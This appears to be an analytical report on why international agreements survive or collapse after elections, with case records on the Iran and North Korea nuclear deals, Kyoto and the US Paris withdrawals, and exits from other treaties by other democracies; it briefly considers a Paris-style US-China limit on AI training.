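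The talks failed in 2022, and the missing guarantee was only one of the reasons. Iran also wanted the United States to stop listing its Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Russia delayed the talks in March by demanding protection for its trade with Iran. In the autumn, Iran's violent response to protests and its supply of drones to Russia made a deal much harder for Biden to defend. The demand for a guarantee may also have been partly a bargaining tactic, since Iran knew Biden could not meet it.

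### Snapback, strikes and war

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and opened new talks in April. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, mainly over the undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before talks were due to resume, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was.

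Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned a month later. The Trump administration had tried to trigger it in 2020, but nearly the whole Security Council held that a country that had left the deal could not use the deal's procedures. Iran, Russia and China also rejected the European attempt. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations argues that the three European countries had failed for years to keep their side of the deal, and that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad (2026). The Europeans had a better claim to use snapback than Washington because they had stayed in the deal, but by 2025 they were enforcing a deal from which Iran had received little since 2018.

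On 17 February 2026 the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he and the Americans had agreed on "guiding principles" for a settlement (Ada Derana 2026, *Iran says guiding principles agreed with US at nuclear talks*). Eleven days later the United States and Israel began a much larger attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and in mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-paragraph memorandum.

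The US-Iran memorandum (Geo News, *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US*, 2026) reversed the order of steps in the 2015 deal. The United States had to start lifting its naval blockade, allow oil exports and start releasing frozen funds before talks on a final deal could begin. Iran had to start reopening the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, but in the meantime only had to keep its nuclear programme as it was. Araghchi called the sixty days set aside for the talks a test of American compliance and said that "breaking promises is in the nature of US statesmen" (ABP Live, *'Iran Will Block Any Loopholes'*).

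Iran also asked for outside guarantees. The memorandum promises that a binding Security Council resolution will endorse the final deal, a demand that Mint links to the American exit in 2018. Vestnik Kavkaza reported an Iranian parliamentarian as saying that Iran would propose China, Russia and Pakistan as members of a monitoring commission, and would restrict shipping in the strait if the Americans broke their word. The threat to shipping is probably a stronger protection than the resolution. A binding resolution would make an American exit clearly unlawful, which the 2018 exit arguably was not, but the United States could veto any attempt to enforce it.

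The memorandum still failed. Its sanctions relief again took the form of waivers (Associated Press 2026, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*). Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Two days later Iran's ambassador accused Washington of violations and said that Iran would not be bound by the memorandum if they continued (Press TV 2026, *Iran UN envoy warns country won’t be bound by MoU*). In November *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (Sputnik 2026) relayed an anonymous report of a plan to limit enrichment to 3.67%, the same limit as in the 2015 deal. But on 1 December Trump said that he was "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form" (Business Standard, *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*).

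Iran's distrust in 2026 is poor evidence of how elections alone affect trust, because the United States had twice attacked Iran during a period of negotiation, and the same president who signed the memorandum then lost interest in an agreement.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was also a political commitment that never went to the Senate. North Korea froze a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. In return, an American-led group would supply two reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was running. The United States and North Korea also promised to reduce trade barriers within three months and to move towards normal relations.

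Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and many of them regarded the deal as a reward for blackmail. Congress attached conditions to the money for oil and often provided less than the programme needed, so shipments arrived late. President Clinton eased trade sanctions only slightly in 1995 and did not ease them substantially until 2000. Builders did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002, when the reactor should have been nearly finished. North Korea caused some of the delay by objecting to a South Korean reactor design, landing commandos from a submarine in South Korea in 1996 and firing a rocket over Japan in 1998.

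Clinton had been close to a further deal on missiles when George W. Bush succeeded him in January 2001. Bush suspended the talks for a review, and a year later he named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". But the Framework remained in force, and the oil deliveries continued.

By then North Korea had been working secretly on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The work probably began in the late 1990s. The Framework froze only the plutonium sites, but it also committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. American officials confronted North Korean officials in October 2002 and said that the North Koreans had admitted to the programme, which North Korea then denied. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges.

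The American-led group stopped the oil deliveries in November 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

### How far the adversaries were to blame

Defenders of the American record say both deals failed because of the other side's conduct. For North Korea this is largely right. Its secret programme began before Bush took office, so his election can't have caused it. Late oil deliveries and a slow reactor project were also much smaller failings than secretly developing a way to build a bomb. These delays may have encouraged North Korea to hedge, but it could equally have planned to cheat from the start, and outsiders have no good evidence of its motives.

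Even so, Washington had a choice about how to respond. The plutonium freeze had held for eight years under inspection, and the enrichment programme was still years from producing a weapon. Ending the oil shipments in response to the enrichment programme led to the end of the plutonium freeze. North Korea's cheating gave opponents of the deal a good reason to end it, which they already wanted to do. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the Framework.

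The objection is weaker for Iran. The documents Israel revealed did show that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons work, and its undeclared uranium breached its inspection duties. But Trump's other complaints concerned missiles and armed groups, which the negotiators had left out of the deal, and expiry dates that the United States had accepted. Those dates were a reasonable ground for seeking a successor agreement but a poor reason to leave in 2018, because leaving freed Iran from the enrichment limit more than twelve years early.

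A different election result would probably have mattered more for the Iran deal than for the North Korean one. Hillary Clinton, who lost to Trump in 2016, had supported the JCPOA and would almost certainly have stayed in it in 2018, since inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Al Gore, who lost to Bush in 2000, would have faced the same evidence of North Korean enrichment that Bush did. He might have kept the plutonium freeze while negotiating over enrichment, but he could not have carried on with the Framework as if North Korea had kept its word.

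## Case record: Kyoto, Paris and United States climate commitments

The United States has also gone back on climate commitments, where it could not claim that a partner had secretly cheated, as it could with North Korea. It signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each reversal came after the presidency changed parties.

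Both agreements grew out of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which set up the annual climate conferences. The convention gave developed countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Sue Biniaz, for decades the State Department's lead climate lawyer, recalled in *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program, that Republican senators accepted the convention because this aim was not binding. She said they also sought and received an assurance, though not an ironclad one, that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate.

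### Kyoto: a target the Senate had already rejected

In 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate new targets for developed countries and no new commitments for developing ones. On 25 July 1997, before the negotiations had finished, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0. It opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would require developed countries to limit their emissions without requiring developing countries to do so in the same period.

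Chuck Hagel, the resolution's Republican sponsor, said in the debate that negotiating a treaty with "no hope of ratification" did not help American credibility (Congressional Record, 1997). He also doubted that global warming was a problem. John Kerry, a Democrat who defended the science, voted for the resolution too, so the unanimous vote included both senators who wanted no treaty and senators who wanted a broader one. Several speakers warned that China would emit more than the United States by 2015, which happened in about 2006.

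The American negotiators had planned to offer a return to 1990 emissions levels. In Kyoto that December, Vice President Al Gore told them to be more flexible, and they accepted a target of 7% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The real concession was smaller than it looked, because part of the change came from new rules for counting gases and forests. Developing countries, including China, accepted no targets, so the deal did not meet the first of the Senate's two conditions.

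The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998 but said it would not submit the treaty to the Senate until key developing countries participated meaningfully. The administration never submitted it. Congress meanwhile barred federal agencies from spending money to implement the protocol before the Senate approved it.

On 13 March 2001 George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the economy. In the same letter he dropped his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. About two weeks later the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the administration had no interest in implementing the protocol.

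### Was it involuntary defection?

This counts as involuntary defection only if Clinton and Gore meant to keep the deal. They probably wanted the United States to join, and they had some reason to hope it would. The Byrd-Hagel resolution was only advisory. Argentina and Kazakhstan said in November 1998 that they would take on targets voluntarily, and if China and India had followed, some senators might have changed their minds.

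But China and India had refused throughout the negotiations, and Clinton needed 67 votes from a Senate in which nobody had opposed the resolution. He had little prospect of keeping his conditional promise. It was close to a promise that everyone knew to be empty, though it was not a deception, since the Senate had voted in public and Clinton had stated his condition.

Other governments made concessions to secure American participation. The United States had insisted on emissions trading, which lets a country that cuts more than required sell the surplus to one that cuts less. The European Union had wanted tight limits on trading. The trading rules stayed in the protocol after the Americans left, so the Europeans could not take back their concession, just as France could not recover what it had conceded at the 1919 peace conference. But the Europeans lost far less than France, and in 2005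 they opened a large carbon market themselves.

The 2000 election probably affected how the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol more than whether it did. A President Gore would have kept negotiating, but he would have faced much the same Senate as Clinton did.

### How the other parties went ahead

Kyoto would enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% of those emissions, which left 63.9% among the other developed countries, enough to meet the threshold. Without Russia's 17.4% as well, the total could reach only 46.5%, so Bush's decision gave Russia a veto over the protocol's entry into force.

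Russia used its bargaining power over the Kyoto Protocol to win concessions. In November 2001 the other parties agreed to nearly double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union settled terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force in February 2005. The American refusal to ratify had delayed the protocol and loosened its limits but did not stop it. Later, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia declined new targets for the years after 2012.

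Bush's complaint about China and India had substance. The protocol covered a shrinking share of the world's emissions, and by 2012 neither of the two largest emitters had a target under it. But rich countries had caused most of the warming so far, and the convention the Senate approved in 1992 said they should take the lead.

Rejecting Kyoto also weakened Bush's position when he later wanted a different climate agreement. According to a blog post from Columbia Law School, his administration came to seek a flexible agreement that included every major emitter, much like the Paris Agreement. It ran out of time, and it probably had too little credibility on climate change to draw other countries away from the Kyoto model. The post adds that perhaps no American government could have done so in 2008.

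### How Kyoto shaped the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, lets each country write its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. A country must submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to reach the target. China and India submitted targets too.

The Americans needed every part of this to avoid a Senate vote. One late draft provided that developed countries "shall" lead by setting economy-wide targets. American lawyers thought that word would create a legal obligation and force Obama to ask for a vote, so the organisers changed it to "should" and presented the change as correcting an error. The agreement does contain some binding duties, such as reporting. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) cites the view of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an environmental group, that Paris needed no vote because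 it elaborates a treaty the Senate had already approved.

The text of the Byrd-Hagel resolution covered later agreements as well as Kyoto. In *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, Biniaz found it curious that neither the Trump administration nor the Senate seemed to use the resolution when judging whether to stay in Paris. The Paris agreement arguably met the Senate's main condition, because it treated Chinese and American targets alike and made neither binding.

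As with the Iran deal, Obama joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, which made it easy for his successor to leave. But Republicans held 54 Senate seats in 2015, so his realistic alternative was to stay out.

Washington and Beijing could model an AI agreement on the Paris Agreement, with each government announcing its own limit on training. The agreement would probably not need a Senate vote, but each government could relax its limit whenever it liked. That freedom would matter more for AI than it does for emissions, which accumulate over decades.

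### The exit clause and the two withdrawals

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement lets a country give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that country for three years. The withdrawal takes effect one year later, or on a later date if the notice specifies one. A new member is therefore bound for at least four years, the length of a US presidential term.

Governments hurried to ratify the agreement in 2016, and it entered into force on 4 November, four days before the election that Donald Trump won. The earliest he could withdraw the United States was therefore 4 November 2020, the day after the next election.

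| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives notice on the first permitted day |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden accepts the agreement again on his first day in office |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again, after 107 days outside |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second exit on his first day back in office |
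| 27 January 2025 | The United States gives notice |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |

The first exit took nearly three and a half years from announcement to effect, and the second took one year and a week. The second was faster because the agreement's three-year restriction on withdrawal had already expired. The restriction starts when the agreement enters into force for the country concerned, according to the clause reproduced in *United States of America* (2025), the United Nations' official notice of the second exit. For the United States, the new three-year period ran from February 2021 to February 2024, under Biden, who did not want to leave.

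If a Democrat won in 2028 and rejoined early in the term, the three-year waiting period would again run out before the term ended, in 2032. A successor who took office in January 2033 could then leave within a year. The waiting period delayed Trump in 2017 only because the agreement had entered into force just before his election.

Trump could have left Paris sooner by leaving the Framework Convention, because under the convention's rules a country that leaves it also leaves the agreements made under it. The United States had belonged to the convention for more than twenty years, so he could have left both on one year's notice and been out of Paris by the middle of 2018. Biniaz understood that some officials wanted this, while others wanted to stay in Paris and lower the American target. They compromised by leaving Paris and staying in the convention.

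Trump objected that Paris was unfair to American workers and easy on China, but officials who wanted to stay had a strong argument that he could relieve any burden on the United States by choosing a weaker target. White House lawyers feared that environmental groups would challenge a weaker target in American courts by citing a clause that allows a country to adjust its target "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The drafters mostly did not read the clause as a ban on lowering a target, and the risk was probably small.

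The United States remained a formal member during the long wait, but it could still drop its policies at once. On the day he announced the withdrawal, Trump said the country would immediately stop implementing the agreement, including its emissions target and its payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries. This broke no obligation, because neither the target nor the funding pledge was binding. American negotiators kept attending the talks, but in Trump's second term the United States sent no delegation to the annual conferences of 2025 and 2026, although it was still a party to Paris during the 2025 conference.

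### Leaving the Framework Convention

Trump's memorandum of January 2026 made the United States the first country to announce it was leaving the convention itself. The government gave notice on 27 February, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and the country remains a member for a year after that.

Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so leaving the convention makes it harder for a future president to rejoin the agreement. Biniaz had heard that some officials disliked how easily Biden had rejoined and wanted to make it harder next time, though she offered this as only one possible motive among several. Unlike in 2017, the administration also had nobody likely to defend the convention.

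The United States could return quickly under international law. It would rejoin the convention 90 days after submitting the necessary document, and could rejoin Paris 30 days after submitting a second. The dispute is over whether the Senate's 1992 consent still counts under American law.

Galbraith's argument that the Senate's consent to a treaty survives a president's withdrawal began as a suggestion Biniaz made at a 2017 workshop. Biniaz had noticed that Congress passed laws allowing presidents to join the International Labour Organization and UNESCO. For each body, one president joined, another left, and a third rejoined under the original law without asking Congress again. She saw no reason why the Senate's consent to a treaty should work differently. In both cases lawmakers permit the president to join without ordering him to, and his decision to leave does not cancel their permission.

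The argument for rejoining without another Senate vote is weakest where it compares the Senate's consent to a law. An act of Congress normally stays in force until Congress repeals it, but a sceptic could say the Senate consented to a single ratification, which George H. W. Bush carried out in 1992. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School told Carbon Brief there was a very strong case for rejoining without another vote. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School said nobody had tested the theory in court. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thought the United States could not rejoin without the Senate. A new law passed by both houses would settle the matter, but opponents in the Senate could usually block it unless it had 60 votes.

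The stronger legal argument seems to favor an easy return, but other countries would then have a member that could leave just as easily. American politicians have begun to admit this problem. At the climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, Democrats who had just won congressional elections promised that the United States would return to Paris "with humility". *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari on what her side said after Trump's first term, before voters elected him again: "We told our partners that period was an aberration".

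### What happened to membership and negotiations

*International climate policy after Paris* found that the first American exit triggered no further defections. The second left the United States outside the agreement with only Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*. Nearly 200 countries still took part in the November 2026 conference.

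China said on 21 January 2025 that it was "concerned" about Trump's decision and would stay in the Paris agreement. AFP's *China says committed to WHO, Paris climate deal after US pulls out* (2025) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman also questioned Washington's "credibility" at the same press conference, but he was talking about Cuba rather than the Paris agreement. Biden had taken Cuba off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Trump had put it back within days.

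The other members' decision to stay in the Paris Agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem that an AI agreement would survive an American exit. Paris members set their own targets, so they give up little by staying and have little reason to follow the United States out. Many also want cheap solar power and cleaner air regardless of what other countries do. Under a mutual limit on AI, China would be holding back something valuable in return for American restraint, and it would have no reason to continue if the United States quit.

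The American absence made negotiations harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. Todd Stern, who led the American delegation in Paris, wrote in Brookings' *The Paris Agreement* (2018) that the lack of high-level American involvement was a problem for talks on the agreement's detailed rules, though not the only one. Governments agreed on most of those rules in December 2018.

The November 2026 conference, by contrast, collapsed without an agreement. The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026) quoted James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean countries' delegation, as saying that no party had enough weight to bring the others together. The United States had often done so, and Biniaz had predicted that its absence would make agreement harder. But the main dispute, described in CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*, was over phasing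 out fossil fuels. An American delegation sent by Trump would hardly have helped to settle it, so the talks would have lacked a supportive American government even if the United States had never left.

The administration has also opposed climate agreements within an organisation it still belongs to. In 2025 it threatened countries with tariffs, and their negotiators with visa restrictions, if they backed an International Maritime Organization plan to cut shipping emissions. The members postponed the plan.

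### Money

American payments to the Green Climate Fund have started and stopped with changes of president. Obama pledged $3 billion and paid $1 billion, half of it three days before he left office. Trump paid nothing in his first term. Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged a further $3 billion. In 2025 Trump cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid, and in January 2026 his administration said it would leave the fund and give up its seat on the board. Over roughly a decade, two presidents pledged a total of $6 billion and paid $2 billion.

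The United States normally provides about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat. It stopped paying in 2025, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the shortfall. The United States has also supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. These payments fell in 2017, later resumed, and stopped again in 2025. They total only about $67 million over the panel's whole history. Private donors can replace sums of this size but are unlikely to replace $4 billion.

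### Targets and emissions

Presidents set four major American emissions targets between 1997 and 2024, and a successor from the other party dropped each of them.

| President | Target | What the successor did |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1997 | 7% below 1990, averaged over 2008–2012 | Bush rejected it in 2001 |
| Obama, 2015 | 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | Trump stopped working towards it in 2017 |
| Biden, 2021 | 50–52% below 2005 by 2030 | Trump abandoned it in 2025 |
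| Biden, 2024 | At least 61% below 2005 by 2035 | Trump abandoned it in 2025 |

Biden announced the last of these targets in December 2024, six weeks after Trump won the election. Like Clinton at Kyoto, he promised something he had good reason to think the country would not do. He could at least hope that state governments, companies and a later president would use the target as a guide. When Trump dropped it, emissions were about 17% below their 2005 level, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

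The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the American exit would cancel about 0.1°C of expected progress on warming by 2100. A year later, its next report raised the warming expected if countries keep their pledges from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. The report attributed the increase to the American exit and revised estimates of past emissions, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

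However, the forecast based on countries' current policies stayed at 2.8°C. The gap between governments' pledges and their policies even appeared to narrow. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) attributes this largely to the forecasters no longer counting the American pledge. Much of the measured effect of the exit therefore comes from removing a pledge that American policy was already far from meeting.

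Formal membership has had little connection with what the United States emits. In 2020, the year of the first exit, its emissions fell to about a fifth below their 2005 level, mainly because of the pandemic. That met a less demanding goal Obama had set in 2009. In 2025, while the United States was still a party to Paris, its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, more than in any other country. That year it also openly violated the convention, while still a party to it, by failing to report its emissions.

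Domestic climate policy has also changed with elections, and sometimes through the courts. Obama's main rule for power stations was part of his plan to meet his Paris target, but the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, two months after the conference, and Trump's officials repealed it in 2019. In 2022 Democrats in Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy without a single Republican vote. Republicans ended the credits for new wind and solar projects three years later, so legislation protected the policy only briefly. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) adds that the Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, weakened fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles, and reversed the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health.

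The United States could have made these reversals without leaving the Paris Agreement, and most of the increase in its emissions would probably still have happened. The exits matter more for their effect on the credibility of American promises, since a government deciding whether to rely on the next American target now has four earlier ones to consider.

Some American climate policy survives a change of president because states control it. A study by the University of Maryland and America Is All In, a coalition of mostly Democratic officials, estimated that existing state policies, market trends and cheaper technology could cut emissions by as much as 46% from 2005 levels by 2035. That estimate is optimistic and comes from groups that want such cuts, and no state can commit the whole country to reaching it.

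## Case record: exits and refusals by other democracies

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada ratified it and then became the only country to withdraw. The exits and refusals of other democracies help show how much of the American record comes from elections and parliaments in general, and how much from the way the United States is governed.

### Cost and a change of government

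Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 and promised that emissions would average 6% below their 1990 level over 2008–2012. Emissions rose while the Liberals were in power, and the Conservative Stephen Harper, who became prime minister in 2006, said that Canada could not meet the target. He led a minority government, so in 2007 the opposition parties were able to pass a law ordering him to prepare plans for meeting it. His government published plans but admitted in them that Canada would miss the target. Harper won a majority in May 2011 and gave a year's notice of withdrawal that December. Canada left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended. Parliament never voted on the exit itself, although it repealed the 2007 law.

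Harper's environment minister said that staying would mean buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of emission credits abroad. Kyoto's rules would also have required Canada to make up its shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada avoided both obligations by leaving just before they fell due, much like the state Helfer warned about, which leaves before its own turn to perform. The election explains Canada's exit better than its failure to meet the target, because the Liberals had ratified the target without a workable plan to meet it. When they returned to power in 2015, they embraced the Paris Agreement but did not rejoin Kyoto.

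Japan left the International Whaling Commission without any change of government. The commission had banned commercial whaling in the 1980s, but Japan kept hunting whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 the commission's members rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. That December, Japan's cabinet decided to leave, without a vote in parliament, and gave notice on the 26th. The exit took effect on 30 June 2019.

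Japanese ships resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in Japan's own waters. Outside the treaty, Japan could no longer rely on the research exemption, so it gave up its Antarctic hunt, which had been killing 333 minke whales a year. Its opponents had wanted the hunt to end for decades. This case supports Helfer's view that a government which cannot accept a treaty may do less harm by leaving than by staying and stretching the rules.

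### A parliament that refused and voters who left

The European Defence Community began as a French idea. In 1950 Prime Minister René Pleven proposed a European army, which would let West Germany rearm without a national army. France and five other countries signed the treaty on 27 May 1952. Over the next two years France had three more prime ministers, and the first two never risked a vote on it. The third, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other signatories for changes, which they refused. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to end its debate without considering the text, which defeated the treaty. Mendès France and his ministers abstained.

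Four of the other five signatories had already ratified. West Germany had the most to lose, because the agreement ending the Allied occupation depended on the defence treaty. Western governments quickly repaired the damage by admitting West Germany to NATO in May 1955. An ordinary majority in a divided parliament can evidently defeat a treaty too. France had no two-thirds rule like the American one, and no election caused the reversal, since the deputies who voted in 1954 had won their seats the year before France signed.

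British voters chose to leave the European Union against the advice of most members of Parliament. David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, had promised a referendum partly to manage a split in his party, and 52% voted to leave on 23 June 2016. Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 under Article 50 of the EU's treaty, which allows two years for negotiating terms. The House of Commons then rejected the negotiated terms three times, and Britain and the EU extended the deadline three times. Britain left on 31 January 2020, after an election had given Boris Johnson a majority for leaving.

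The long notice gave companies and governments time to prepare, but for most of it nobody knew what to prepare for. In September 2020 a British minister told Parliament that a government bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way", by overriding parts of the exit agreement that covered Northern Ireland. The government dropped those clauses from the bill three months later, after a settlement with the EU. As the common claim about democracies would predict, ministers had announced the intended breach in Parliament, but this probably did little to reassure the EU.

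### A changed threat: landmines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. No country had left it until 2025, when five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave. On 18 March the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland followed within weeks.

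| Country | Vote in parliament (2025) | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the parliamentary approval "formal, but rushed". The organisation helped found the campaign for the ban, so it is not a neutral observer, but the vote margins suggest that few legislators needed persuading. Governing and opposition parties voted together, and a different election result in any of the five countries would probably not have changed the outcome.

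Supporters of leaving argued that Russia had never joined the convention and had used mines extensively in Ukraine, so the treaty restricted only the countries Russia might attack. The Trump administration made the same complaint about China and the INF Treaty. Opponents replied that mines kill and injure civilians as well as soldiers and remain dangerous for decades. The 101 Nobel laureates who appealed against the withdrawals included Lech Wałęsa, a former president of Poland. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that the remaining parties expressed "regret" at their meeting that December, wording that several Latin American countries and New Zealand thought too weak. No mass departure has followed. Lebanon joined in 2026, and the convention still has 162 parties.

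Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million or more mines to comply with the convention. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Finland would then start replacing its mines about two and a half years after giving notice of withdrawal, although the notice period was six months. A country whose partner had left an agreement could face the same delay in replacing the weapons it gave up.

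Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the convention, if a country is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its exit does not take effect until the conflict ends. Ukraine had used mines since 2022 while still a party, and in July 2025 it declared that it had "suspended" the treaty. The other parties answered that the convention does not allow suspension. The drafters had presumably wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when it matters most, but Ukraine's government, fighting for its survival, openly broke the rules while the limit on exit kept it a party.

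Lithuania, citing the same reason, had already become the first country to leave the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Parliament approved the exit in July 2024 by 103 votes to 1, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. An election between those last two dates brought the opposition Social Democrats to power, and they did not cancel the notice, though they could have.

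### Policy conflict: the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 lets foreign energy investors take a government to international arbitration. An oil company can use it to demand compensation if a new law closes its project, which makes some climate policies more expensive. Italy left at the start of 2016. France, Germany, Poland, Spain, the Netherlands, Britain and several others followed between 2023 and 2025. Years of talks on reforming the treaty had produced a text that many of them thought too weak. The EU left on 28 June 2025, after the European Parliament consented by 560 votes to 43.

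These governments ranged from Polish nationalists to Spanish socialists, so one political camp's victory does not explain the exits. Their procedures also differed, since Poland passed a law while British ministers simply announced their decision and gave notice.

An exit takes effect after one year, but a sunset clause protects existing investments for another twenty. Rockhopper, a British company, relied on this clause after Italy refused it permission to drill for oil near the Italian coast. It brought its claim in 2017, more than a year after Italy had left the treaty, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it roughly €190 million. A review panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty. EU members have declared that the clause does not apply to claims by investors from one member against another, but arbitrators have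 often rejected EU arguments of this kind.

The twenty-year tail gives far stronger protection than a notice period, because it covers people who acted on the treaty before a state left. It works because a tribunal can calculate the value of a lost investment and the investor can pursue the state's assets abroad. If a government held back its weapons or its AI programme under an agreement and another state then left, its loss would be much harder to value, and it would have no comparable way to collect compensation.

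### Two interrupted exits

On 30 October 2025 Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, voted 56 to 32 to leave the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women. Euronews' *Parlamento letão vota para sair do tratado sobre violência doméstica* (2025) notes that the same parliament had ratified the convention, which had been in force for Latvia only since 2024. No election took place between ratification and the vote to leave. The Union of Greens and Farmers, one of the three parties in the governing coalition, sided with the opposition, whose main complaint was that the treaty promotes "gender ideology".

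The convention requires only about three months' notice, so Latvia could have left by the spring of 2026. But President Edgars Rinkēvičs returned the withdrawal law to parliament and asked deputies to leave the decision to the next one. More than 10,000 people protested in Riga, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). On 5 November 2025, parliament voted 53 to 18 to set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for proposals on the law, bb.lv reported. This delayed the decision until after the October 2026 election.

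The United List, which had backed withdrawal while in opposition, won that election but has not hurried to complete the withdrawal. Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs, the party's candidate to stay in the post, said the party had opposed ratification but had not promised an immediate exit, according to the Latvian outlet Jauns.lv. One of the party's leaders proposed a pause after the election, partly because a hasty exit could hurt Latvia while the EU was preparing its long-term budget. Kulbergs suggested a consultative referendum, but a constitutional lawyer said this would require amending the constitution.

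His new coalition, with 51 of the 100 seats, took office on 17 November after a parliamentary vote of 57 to 34 (Fakti.bg, *Latvian Parliament approves Kulbergs’ second government*). Latvia was still a party at that point. The new parliament can still take up the withdrawal bill, so the president's intervention has only delayed a decision.

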